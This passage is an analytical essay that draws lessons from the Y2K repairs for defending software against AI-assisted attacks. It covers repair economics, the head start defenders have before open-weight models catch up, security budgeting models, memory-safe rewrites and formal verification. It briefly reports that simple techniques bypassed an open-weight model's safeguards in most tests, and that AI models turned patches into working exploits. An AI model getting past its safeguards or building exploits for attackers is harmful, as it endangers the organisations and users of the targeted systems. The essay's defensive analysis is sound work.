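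Few people seriously dispute that some repairs were necessary. The Visa machines were already rejecting cards in ordinary use. In the comments on *Y2K*, a retrospective from 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin agrees that the repairs succeeded for large organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. Anderson told the BBC 15 years after the event that without any preparation "lots of stuff would have broken", although most of the damage would have been minor and easy to repair.

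The spending was easier to justify at first than by mid-1999, after test results had cleared much of the equipment. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. Engineers later found that lifts had no Y2K problem, but Heathrow could not have known that when it began checking. A practitioner quoted in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* estimated that about 70% of the concern had proved unfounded, but said people had to do the research anyway.

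Some experts remained unsure until the date change. At the January 2000 conference, someone asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he had not told people that the power grid would work. He said that he and his colleagues had been fairly confident but might have missed something.

Rankin compares the spending to insurance, which is not a waste just because the house doesn't burn down. In December 1999 he put the chance of a major failure at no more than 1 in 20, but that was the risk left after the repairs, and the value of the insurance depends on how much risk the repairs had removed. Someone judging the decision in advance might have believed that $100 billion of American spending would remove a 50% chance of serious failures. In that case, the spending was worthwhile if those failures would have cost more than $200 billion. For someone looking back who accepts the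 first row of the table, the reduction was 15%, so the failures would have had to cost more than about $670 billion, or roughly 7% of annual US output.

The claim that organisations spent the money efficiently has the least support. Thomas defends the effort, but he says suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their products and services. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. One Cambridge department asked the university for a new microwave oven for its staffroom. The government's Medical Devices Agency refused to run a shared information service, so Britain's hospitals all had to write to the same equipment makers, and they got the same evasive answers.

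Koskinen said no bank, power company or telephone company he knew of thought it could have done as well for half the money. But few of them could check this, because a company that repaired everything could not tell which repairs it could have skipped.

A programme can also be well worth its total cost and still waste most of the money spent on it. Suppose a company spends $2 million repairing its payroll and billing software, which avoids an expected loss of $50 million. It then spends $8 million checking telephones, door locks and office equipment, which avoids an expected loss of $500,000. The whole programme saves about five times what it costs, but the company would have been $7.5 million better off if it had stopped after the first $2 million.

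Thomas and Quiggin may disagree partly because they saw different ends of this range. Thomas worked with banks, airports and oil companies, while Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports. That body had no systems that relied on correct dates, yet the official advice extended to checking its microwave ovens. Governments did not publish figures separating the two kinds of spending. According to Quiggin, Australia's official account of its estimated A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

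## What changes when the threat is an attacker and the date is unknown?

On 1 October 1999, three months before the rollover, the US government's auditors set out what Y2K could teach people who defend computers against attack. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) lists eight factors that had helped the repairs: leadership from Congress and the president, awareness of how much depended on computers, enough technical staff, standard guidance, working relationships with private companies, regular checks on progress, a centre for tracking incidents, and better everyday management of technology.

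All eight are about organising a large repair job, so they apply to vulnerabilities nearly as well as to date faults. But the government had been slower to apply them to security. OMB collected quarterly reports on Y2K, for example, but nobody collected similar reports on security. Audits in fiscal year 1999 found significant security weaknesses at 22 of the largest federal agencies, as agencies were finishing their Y2K repairs. In early 1998, intruders had attacked Defense Department computers through an already well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system.

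GAO warned that, unlike Y2K, protecting infrastructure "will be an ongoing challenge", because risks, priorities and defences would keep changing. Organisations would have to repeat their inventories and rankings regularly. Officials who read a draft disagreed about how to pay for this. John Koskinen thought agencies could put security in their ordinary budgets, since the work had no known completion date. The head of a federal subcommittee on infrastructure protection thought technology chiefs would have serious problems without extra money like the Y2K emergency fund. An ordinary budget suits work that never ends, but security then has to compete with other projects every year without a deadline to justify putting it first.

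### Attackers choose the target and the moment

Date faults struck regardless of who owned the system, but an attacker can pick the hospital with the weakest defences or wait for cold weather before cutting off the power, as Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. 1 January 2000 fell on a holiday weekend, when many organisations were closed and had extra technical staff on duty. An attacker would be unlikely to choose a time so convenient for defenders.

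Attackers also change their methods when something stops them, which makes a half-finished repair programme worth less than it was for Y2K. A company that repaired 90 of 100 equally faulty systems before 2000 prevented about 90% of its failures. But if a network has 100 vulnerabilities, any one of which would let an intruder in, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one. Fixing 90 of them lowers the attacker's chance of getting in only to about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the company must fix 99 to lower it to 10%.

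This example describes a network with no other defences, so it exaggerates the problem. But it shows why the share of flaws fixed, a reasonable measure of progress in 1999, can be misleading for security.

### Both sides can use the search and the patch

Unlike a tool that found two-digit years, a model that finds vulnerabilities helps attackers as well as defenders. Lohn thinks people easily overstate the similarity between attack and defence, because many defensive measures have no offensive use. Examples include asking users for a second proof of identity, limiting who can open which files, and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. These measures can also protect against undiscovered flaws.

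It is harder to keep patches from helping attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a freely available model turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that the typical gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use by attackers has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years. Organisations take 243 days on average to patch. The three-hour and 243-day figures probably cover different sets of flaws, since attackers never use most flaws, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

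The result is a conflict between the interests of those who fix quickly and those who fix slowly, which Y2K did not have. A bank that repaired its date faults early left slower banks no worse off, and they might learn from its tests. But when a software company publishes a security patch, it protects customers who install it at once and may leave those who wait a month in more danger than before.

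### Repairs go out of date

In December 1999 the Social Security Administration certified 284 programs as free of date errors. If the check was right, the certification stayed valid until someone changed the programs. A security check can rule out only the flaws that today's tools can find, so an attacker with better tools may later find others in the same unchanged programs.

Those tools are improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a person would need for the hacking tasks that AI models can complete unaided. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase per year. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above that trend. So if a search finds no vulnerabilities in a program in January, the program may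 need another search in June, even if its code hasn't changed.

Murphy and Stone note that a system that never changes contains a finite number of vulnerabilities, so a defender who spends enough could in principle find them all. But real systems keep getting new features and updates, and even a security fix can add a flaw. Y2K teams mostly avoided this problem because once programmers knew to write four-digit years, new code added few date faults and the number remaining kept falling.

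AI also helps programmers write code faster, which could cancel the benefit of faster repairs. Suppose that each month a company adds 40 vulnerabilities to its code and finds and removes 10% of the existing ones. The total settles at 400, where removals equal additions. If AI doubles the removal rate to 20%, the total falls to 200. If AI also doubles the amount of new code, with as many flaws per line as before, the total returns to 400.

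The number of flaws per line of code may change. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes AI-written code in early 2026 as generally full of vulnerabilities, but predicts that searching and patching will become a normal part of development. New programs might then have no easily found flaws. That would make hardening more like Y2K, with old faults to fix and few new ones.

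### Most flaws never lead to an attack

The defenders' job is easier than the number of flaws suggests. VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities. Nobody can be sure in advance which ones, but a flaw that a defender misses will usually go unexploited.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is low, but it may not stay low. Murphy and Stone argue that there have been more vulnerabilities than skilled people to exploit them, and AI could remove that limit. The number of published flaws doubled in 2026 while the share exploited stayed about the same, so attackers apparently exploited more flaws. If a fixed supply of skilled attackers had been the only limit, the share should have fallen by about half. AI may have given attackers more capacity, or perhaps a fairly constant fraction of flaws is worth exploiting.

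Defenders also have more than one barrier. Lohn describes an intruder who has to get a message past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and avoid monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour. A mistake at any stage can end the attack. If four such defences each independently stop 80% of attempts, 0.16% get through (0.2⁴).

That protection weakens if AI lets attackers make many more attempts. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. But every failed attempt gives defenders a chance to notice the attacker, trace the attack and warn others. Some flaws also bypass the barriers. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let outsiders read private data directly from web servers that were open to the public by design.

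### When everyone has the same flaw

The harm an attack does depends partly on how many organisations fail together. If 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious computer failure on a given day, and the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail that day is about one in 13 million. If all 100 depend on the same program and a flaw in it is the only danger, there is a 1% chance that they all fail at once.

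The average is one failed hospital per day in both cases. But when one hospital fails, its neighbours can take its patients and lend it staff. When all of them fail, patients have nowhere to go, and every hospital is calling the same few repair companies. Using two unrelated programs, with 50 hospitals on each, would make the worst outcome rarer but smaller failures more common. The chance of losing all 100 hospitals would fall to 0.01%, and the chance of losing exactly 50 would rise to about 2%.

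Y2K frightened people because millions of programs had the same fault and could fail on the same date. In practice the failures were spread over more than a year, and many were trivial. An attacker with an exploit for a popular product, however, can use it on every unpatched copy on the same day.

In January 2003 a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) called SQL Slammer infected nearly all the vulnerable machines on the internet in less than ten minutes, by Healey's account. The investment bank where he worked in security cut itself off from the internet for a week to install the patch. Worms of that period spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same flaws. He cites an estimate that these worms caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars.

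Such worms became less of a problem partly because customers and policymakers pushed Microsoft to improve its software. The company took 8,500 employees off new Windows features and spent two months retraining them to write secure code. Healey also credits the growth of the security industry and its layered defences. Microsoft's effort is in some ways a closer precedent than Y2K for hardening software against AI, because it dealt with vulnerabilities and real attackers.

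AI could make shared flaws more or less common. Lohn warns that if a few models write most of the world's software, they may repeat the same mistakes everywhere, although developers could tell them to vary their designs. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, people will have AI write more programs for a single user or company, and outsiders will rarely get a copy to study. Shared security products can also cause widespread failures without an attacker. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at airlines and many other businesses.

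### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Defenders in 2026 had no fixed deadline, but they could estimate the length of the adaptation buffer, their head start before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. A company can restrict its own model indefinitely, but the buffer ends when someone else releases an equally capable one.

That is most likely to be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options once people have copies, and users can usually remove its safeguards.

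AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and frontier models on 70 short security tasks and several simulated networks. One simulation requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from Epoch AI. Ee and Kraprayoon give a general figure for AI models based on past trends.

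| Source | Open-weight models | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Ee and Kraprayoon | Past trend, all abilities | about 8 months |
| AISI | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI has more confidence in its results on the short tasks because it has more of them. Its simulated networks had no staff or security software defending them, so they are easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI also warned that GLM-5.2's result does not indicate whether open-weight models will match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

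By late September, Anthropic thought an open-weight model had done roughly that. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as strong at building complete exploits without help, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had an interest in showing that its own restrictions were worthwhile.

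Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. The model was out by mid-September, so a lag of six to seven months means it matched closed models from March or earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two assessments are compatible, because a model can build complete exploits and still be worse at it than Mythos, and the difference changes a defender's timeline only by months.

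A buffer of four to seven months is shorter than the 243 days (about eight months) that organisations take on average to install a patch. Even if patches for every flaw that Mythos Preview could find had been released in April, an average organisation would still have been installing them in December. The buffer also covers only the time until capabilities become widely available. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a hostile government could build its own model sooner, or copy a restricted one by training on its answers.

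Some people think it is already too late to rely on restrictions. When the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took it to mean that the agencies no longer believed these capabilities could be kept from malicious users. That is a good reason not to treat the buffer as protection, but a weaker argument against using whatever time there is, because each new closed model gives defenders a new lead.

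The value of that lead depends on whether stronger models find all the flaws weaker ones find, plus others, or a different set. Lohn imagines a defender's AI that finds a million weaknesses and an attacker's that finds only a thousand. If the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's does, the attacker has nothing left to use once the defender has fixed the million. If the two instead search more or less at random, and the defender has fixed 99.9% of all weaknesses, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand is unfixed (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real models are probably somewhere between these two cases.

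In January 2000 everyone agreed that the Y2K date had passed, but the buffer may end without anyone noticing. After the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures in October 2026, some people began to talk about "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when AI's security risks started to become real, but he took reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

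### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and most lean towards attackers. Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from the literature and asked how AI would change them. Arguments in the same row of the table are not matched pairs.

| Arguments for attackers | Arguments for defenders |
|---|---|
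| They need only one success | They design and arrange their own systems |
| They choose whom to attack | They can limit damage with backups and manual controls |
| They choose when | They can watch everything on their networks |
| They choose what to aim for | They can use as much computing power as they can afford |
| Targets are easy to find | Attackers must get past every layer |
| Defenders must keep systems running | There are more defenders, and they share information |
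| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Attacks take time |
| The same mistakes recur in many products | Attacks risk retaliation |
| Many systems rely on a few key parts | Most attacks are illegal |

Lohn concludes that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and that the subject is too varied for a single answer. One less obvious advantage for defenders is computing power. A defender can run a large model on its own network and give it access to everything there. An intruder inside that network has to use a small model or send data out to a large one, and either could reveal the intrusion. But this doesn't help against attackers who search public code for flaws on their own computers, which is the way much of the 2026 discovery was done.

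Speed probably helps attackers more at first, because they have few approvals to wait for and a faster attack gives less warning. Defenders could gain more later, because they have more delays to remove. Lohn thinks AI could help them most by speeding up patch testing, since writing patches was never the main source of delay.

AI could also weaken the manual fallback that helped some power plants through the Y2K rollover. Lohn warns that organisations may remove manual controls as AI takes over the work, or keep the controls but lose the people who know how to use them. In a car without a steering wheel, for example, the driver could not take over if the software failed.

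Predictions for the next few years vary widely. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe* predicts a period, perhaps lasting a few years, when attackers can easily break into most software, because finding a flaw in a badly designed program is much easier than repairing it. Companies would then offer fewer programs with fewer features until they had rewritten their software more securely. The essay on Schneier on Security describes a more hopeful possible future in which networks find and repair their own flaws. Healey thinks AI may eventually give defenders the advantage, but only after "years of hell".

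These writers disagree less than their tone suggests. All three expect old software to be the main problem and think well-defended new software is possible. They differ mostly on how quickly organisations will repair or replace what they have, which depends as much on budgets and staff as on AI. The Y2K record is encouraging for banks and large companies, which replaced a great deal of old software within a few years, but they had a deadline and knew what they were looking for.

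### Organisations that were never worth attacking

Murphy and Stone compare the cost of an attack with its return to explain why cheaper attacks endanger small organisations that criminals used to ignore. If breaking into a small company takes $10,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $2,000 on average, a rational criminal leaves it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same company becomes a profitable target without having changed anything. (The dollar amounts are only an illustration.)

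Many of these organisations will be caught unprepared, because companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack. This is close to fix on failure, the policy that worked for most small firms in January 2000. Unlike a date error, an attacker can steal the customer list, demand a ransom and return a month later with a different method.

More spending by both attackers and defenders could widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organizations. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which, when both sides invest a little more, attackers benefit if investment was low and defenders benefit if it was already high. A defender who has invested little has probably not found the flaw that the attacker finds, while one who has invested heavily may have found nearly all the flaws. As AI spreads, a large technology company could therefore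 become safer while a small hospital faces more danger.

Lohn thinks that if expert-level AI became widely available, any small organisation could set up its defences as well as a large company does now, and might even be harder to attack because it has fewer systems to protect. This depends on the AI needing little supervision and on the organisation having equipment that someone can update.

Healey expects the "security one percent" and customers of the big AI companies and platforms to get the main benefits first. Industrial controls, old hospital equipment, satellites and home routers usually fall outside that protection. Countries without a leading AI company might have to rely on American or Chinese firms for their defence, and those firms' governments could interfere. In 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to shut down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so even defenders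 with access could not be sure of keeping it.

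## How much should be fixed before attacks come, and where?

An organisation that cannot fix everything has to decide which repairs are worth paying for before an attack. It can compare the cost of a repair now with the expected loss it would prevent, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost. John Quiggin's defence of fix on failure in the Y2K effort depended on failures being few, separate and cheap to repair, but failures caused by attacks may be numerous, linked or expensive to repair.

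### When is it cheaper to wait?

Suppose a company has 1,000 systems, and checking and repairing them costs $20,000 each, or $20 million in total. If it expects 20 of them to fail at different times, and each failure costs $150,000, the company should wait, because the failures would cost only $3 million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one attack disables 400 systems at once, costing $1 million each. The loss would be $400 million, so waiting costs $40 million on average, twice as much as acting now.

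Most of that difference comes from the higher cost of each failure. At $150,000 each, a 10% chance of 400 failures would cost only $6 million on average, and waiting would still be cheaper. As in the earlier example of 100 hospitals, each failure costs more when many happen at once. The most important number in the calculation is therefore the cost per failure when 400 happen in one day, which depends on how the company would cope.

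Nobody knows the chance of such an attack, but the company only has to judge whether it is above the break-even point. If the repairs would prevent the whole loss, they are worth $20 million when the chance is above 5%. If they would prevent only 60% of it, the chance has to be above about 8%. Any outages that the repairs cause raise the break-even point further.

Waiting can also make repairs cheaper, as it did when Y2K tools improved. If the 10% chance covers a full year, a three-month delay adds about $10 million in expected losses, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the $20 million repair bill by more than half.

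### The Gordon–Loeb model

The example treats repair as all or nothing. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend when it can choose any amount. In their model, the expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the loss if it does. Spending lowers only the chance of success, and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The company should stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

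Suppose a company's expected loss is $10 million, and each time it spends a fixed sum, the remaining risk halves. The total it should spend depends on the size of that sum.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |
| $2.5 million | $3.7 million | $3.6 million |
| $5 million | $2.4 million | $7.2 million |
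| $8 million | nothing | $10 million |

The best amount for a company to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of its expected loss, if spending *z* reduces that loss from *E* to *E*·e^(−*kz*). The company's total cost is then lowest when *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*. As a share of *E*, that is ln(*kE*)/(*kE*), which never exceeds 1/e. The share is small when protection is very effective because the company needs little of it, and zero when protection is too ineffective to be worth buying.

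Gordon and Loeb proved the same ceiling for two broad classes of formula, and found that the best amount to spend is usually well below it. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the proof to many other formulas, while Willemson and Hausken showed that the ceiling fails under different assumptions. Gordon and Loeb still recommend it as a general guide to budgeting against AI-driven attacks, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). They advise companies to update their estimates as threats change.

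For the company with 1,000 systems, 37% of the $40 million expected loss is $14.7 million, which is less than the cost of checking everything. If the model's assumptions hold, the company would do better to start with the systems that matter most and stop before checking them all, though checking them all is still better than checking none.

### Where the 37% ceiling fails

The assumption that each dollar does less good than the last is doubtful for some attacks. In the earlier example of a network with 100 vulnerabilities, the last repairs did the most good: fixing the first 90 lowered the attacker's chance of getting in only to about 65%, and fixing nine more lowered it to 10%. In an extreme case, a $9 million project might stop an attack completely, while doing only half of it would achieve nothing. A company with a $10 million expected loss should then spend $9 million, or 90% of that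 loss.

Gordon and Loeb also assumed a single company facing a single threat in a single period. In their model, the company considers only its average loss, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. They wrote that the model does not cover public assets or catastrophic losses, so it can't be used to set a budget for the power grid.

A company may spend too little on security when a breach would harm other people. Murphy and Stone point out that a company is rarely liable for what a breach costs its customers or the public. Suppose the company bears only $1 million of the $10 million expected loss in the table, and halving the risk costs $1 million. Halving it would save the company only $500,000, so it spends nothing. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend $2.8 million.

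Shared software makes this worse. Suppose a flaw in a free component creates an expected loss of $500 for each of 10,000 companies, and fixing it would cost $100,000. The repair would prevent $5 million in expected losses, but no single company has a reason to pay for it.

### What to fix first

Widely shared open-source code should be a high priority for a government or an industry group, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, attackers will probably concentrate on this code too, since flaws are easier to find when the source code is public.

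Even within open-source code, someone has to choose which flaws to fix first. In an early update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings in open-source projects as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If maintainers had relied on the model's ratings, more than a third of the reviewed reports they treated as urgent would have been false or less serious than rated. Funders can narrow the list by starting with components that many products contain and that process files or messages from strangers.

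A single organisation should usually start with its internet-facing systems, because anyone online can try to attack them. It can often take a service offline if nobody outside needs it, such as the login page for a printer or an old database. This takes little effort and also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. The organisation should then patch the services that must stay online before it patches anything else.

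Services that people's lives depend on, such as emergency dispatch or a hospital's drug records, deserve more protection than the average financial loss from an attack would justify. A hospital can't prevent every intrusion, so it also needs to be able to treat patients while its computers are down.

Isolation and recovery reduce the damage from an attack no matter which flaw the attacker used. Suppose the company in the first example spends $3 million dividing its network so that an intruder can reach only 100 systems instead of 400. At $1 million per system, the expected loss falls from $40 million to $10 million, and checking all 1,000 systems is no longer worth the $20 million it would cost. The order matters because a company that started with the checks might never learn that it could have skipped most of them.

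Dividing the systems helps only if the attacker has to spread from one to the next. If all 400 are open to the internet and share a flaw, the attacker can hit each one directly. Recovery still helps in that case, but backups have to be out of the attacker's reach and staff have to practise restoring them, since a backup that takes three weeks to restore will not keep a hospital open.

Old systems are often poor candidates for repair. Gordon and Loeb found that extremely vulnerable information can cost too much to protect, so a company does better to spend its money elsewhere. Their model assumes the company keeps the information where it is, but a real company can switch the old system off. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, much of the software in internet-connected devices has no security team, and some of it cannot be patched.

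Retiring a system removes all its flaws, including the undiscovered ones. As with Y2K, the real cost may be only buying a replacement a few years early. A hospital may not be able to replace a scanner that has ten years of use left, but it can keep the scanner on a separate network until it is replaced.

This suggests that most companies should first disconnect what they can, divide the network, test their backups and patch what remains exposed, and only then pay for a broad search for flaws in minor internal systems. Isolation also makes it safer to leave those minor systems for later, because an intruder can't use them as easily to reach important ones.

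### Rewriting code in memory-safe languages

Some methods remove a whole class of flaws, whereas a patch removes only one. These methods take more work at first but leave fewer flaws to find and patch later.

Memory errors are the most important class of bug. In C and C++, which most operating systems and browsers are written in, a programmer can accidentally let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker may be able to use the mistake to take control of the machine. Memory errors have accounted for about 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large products such as Windows and the Chrome browser. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them by rejecting risky code when it is compiled or by stopping the program before it can access the wrong memory.

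Google started to write more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. By 2024, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24%. This worked because most of the errors had come from new code, while people had gradually found and fixed many of those in the old code. The approach still adds little work, since the company has to write the new code anyway. But AI models can now find flaws that survived for decades, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, so old code is a greater risk than it was in 2019.

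Rewriting old code is much more expensive. If a programmer who costs $200,000 a year can rewrite and test 10,000 lines in that time, rewriting a million-line program would cost $20 million. AI can write the new version faster, but someone still has to confirm that it behaves like the old one. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers used AI to produce a Rust program that runs part of the Python language, then compared it with the standard version on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases, but a company's payroll software might depend on one of them.

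Memory-safe languages also leave other classes of flaws, such as a missing password check. And they let programmers switch off the protections in marked sections of code, which is sometimes necessary to control hardware.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification can rule out a class of flaws without a rewrite. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every allowed input, while testing can cover only the inputs that someone tries.

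Formal verification has usually been too expensive for ordinary software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), its proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for a program of 8,700 lines.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences are no longer enough now that AI can easily find and exploit bugs. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program would finish without a crash or memory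 error for any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The work covered 239 of these test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No person could read them all, but nobody needs to. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that AI suits this work because the checker rejects any nonsense the model writes, and the model has to try again. People have to trust only the checker, which is small, and the statement it checked.

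Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a memory error (a buffer overflow) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These fixes may do more good in the short term than the proofs, because users can install them right away on ordinary computers.

The Anthropic proofs apply to RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or office computers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a whole compiled Linux program on x86, the type in most servers. The Anthropic proofs also leave out programs that do several things at once, programs that load shared code while running, and faulty hardware. They cover a library only as the test programs use it, so another program could call the same library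 differently and still crash it.

A program can also be dangerous without crashing. One that let in anyone who typed an empty password could still pass a proof like this one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the program should do and describing its environment accurately. Their company sells verification, but their argument counts against some of its industry's marketing. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but doesn't feel confident in a system just because somebody calls it formally verified.

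The comparison with seL4 overstates the fall in cost, because the seL4 proof showed that the program did what its specification required, which is much harder than showing that it doesn't crash. Proving the absence of crashes and memory errors is still valuable, because attackers often rely on memory errors. Ordinary security checks go out of date when better search tools arrive, but a better tool will not find a memory error that a correct proof has ruled out, unless the real machine differs from the one assumed in the proof. However, each new release changes the compiled program and needs a new proof.

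Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that security might eventually depend on proving that vulnerabilities are absent rather than racing to patch them. More practically, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* proposes starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the outset how people will adopt the verified versions. It recommends other measures for larger programs and shorter timescales. That seems the right division of effort while defenders have a head start of only months, because patches and isolation have to deal with this year's attacks, while proofs and rewrites can reduce how many patches shared code needs later.

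### Who pays for shared code?

The companies that benefit from a free component could easily afford to maintain it. In the earlier example, $10 from each of the 10,000 companies would pay for a repair that saves each of them $500. But a company gets the same benefit if the other 9,999 pay and it doesn't.

Open-source maintainers receive little money compared with what companies spend on their own security. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. At $200,000 a person, $4 million pays 20 people for a year. The credits help find flaws, but they do not pay volunteers to review the resulting reports. Germany's publicly owned Sovereign Tech Agency had invested more than €20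 million in about 60 open-source projects by the end of 2024.

Manufacturers that build free components into their products are the most obvious source of regular funding. They earn revenue from the code, can pass the cost on to customers, and will soon be responsible under EU law for handling vulnerabilities in what they sell. A shared fund with fixed contributions would stop companies from leaving their competitors to pay. The essay on Schneier on Security describes a possible market in which everyone in a network pays the defender who finds and patches a flaw, though its author admits this "might be a stretch". Such a market would reward individual repairs, but maintainers also need steady pay for testing, releases and support for old versions.

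AI companies should pay for sorting the vulnerability reports that their own models generate, because volunteers otherwise have to do it. The case for government funding is strongest for components that public services depend on and that have no commercial sponsor.

### Who pays for small organisations?

Small organisations need a different kind of help, because a free patch does little for a clinic that has nobody to install it. In 2021 the US Congress approved $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, and required states to pass at least 80% to local governments. Split evenly among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, that 80% comes to about $2,200 a year each, which would not pay for a part-time specialist. ARPA-H's programme for hospital equipment pays for tools that many hospitals could share.

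The money would buy more if it were pooled. A state could hire one team to patch systems and test backups for hundreds of towns, or pay a cloud company to run their services. The towns would then all depend on one supplier, so the contract should require separate backups and a way to keep working if the supplier fails.

Grants that organisations must apply for may also miss those that need them most. Murphy and Stone argue that many firms neglect security because they don't expect an attack, or expect little damage from one, and such firms are unlikely to apply. Offering help automatically, for example to every rural hospital that does not opt out, would reach more of them.

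## How could anyone tell afterwards whether hardening worked?

Governments did little to measure what their Y2K repairs had prevented. Willemssen's September 2000 review of the federal effort for GAO reported that the share of mission-critical systems ready for 2000 had risen from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. Those figures track the work agencies had finished but don't measure how much harm it avoided. GAO drew its lessons largely from a meeting of 22 people and from nine agencies' own accounts, which it did not check. Twenty-five years after the rollover, Quiggin wrote that almost no serious research had compared the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

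A government that pays for hardening against AI-driven attacks can do better only if it decides in advance how to judge the results.

### What to write down in advance

A useful forecast gives a date and two numbers, one with the programme and one without it. For example, a health ministry might predict in January that attackers will shut down the computers of 20 of its 400 hospitals by December if it does nothing, and eight if it pays for separate networks and tested backups. The ministry should also state in advance what result would count against the programme, such as no difference in shutdowns between the hospitals that got help in January and those still waiting in December. Otherwise officials can pick whichever measure of success looks best afterwards.

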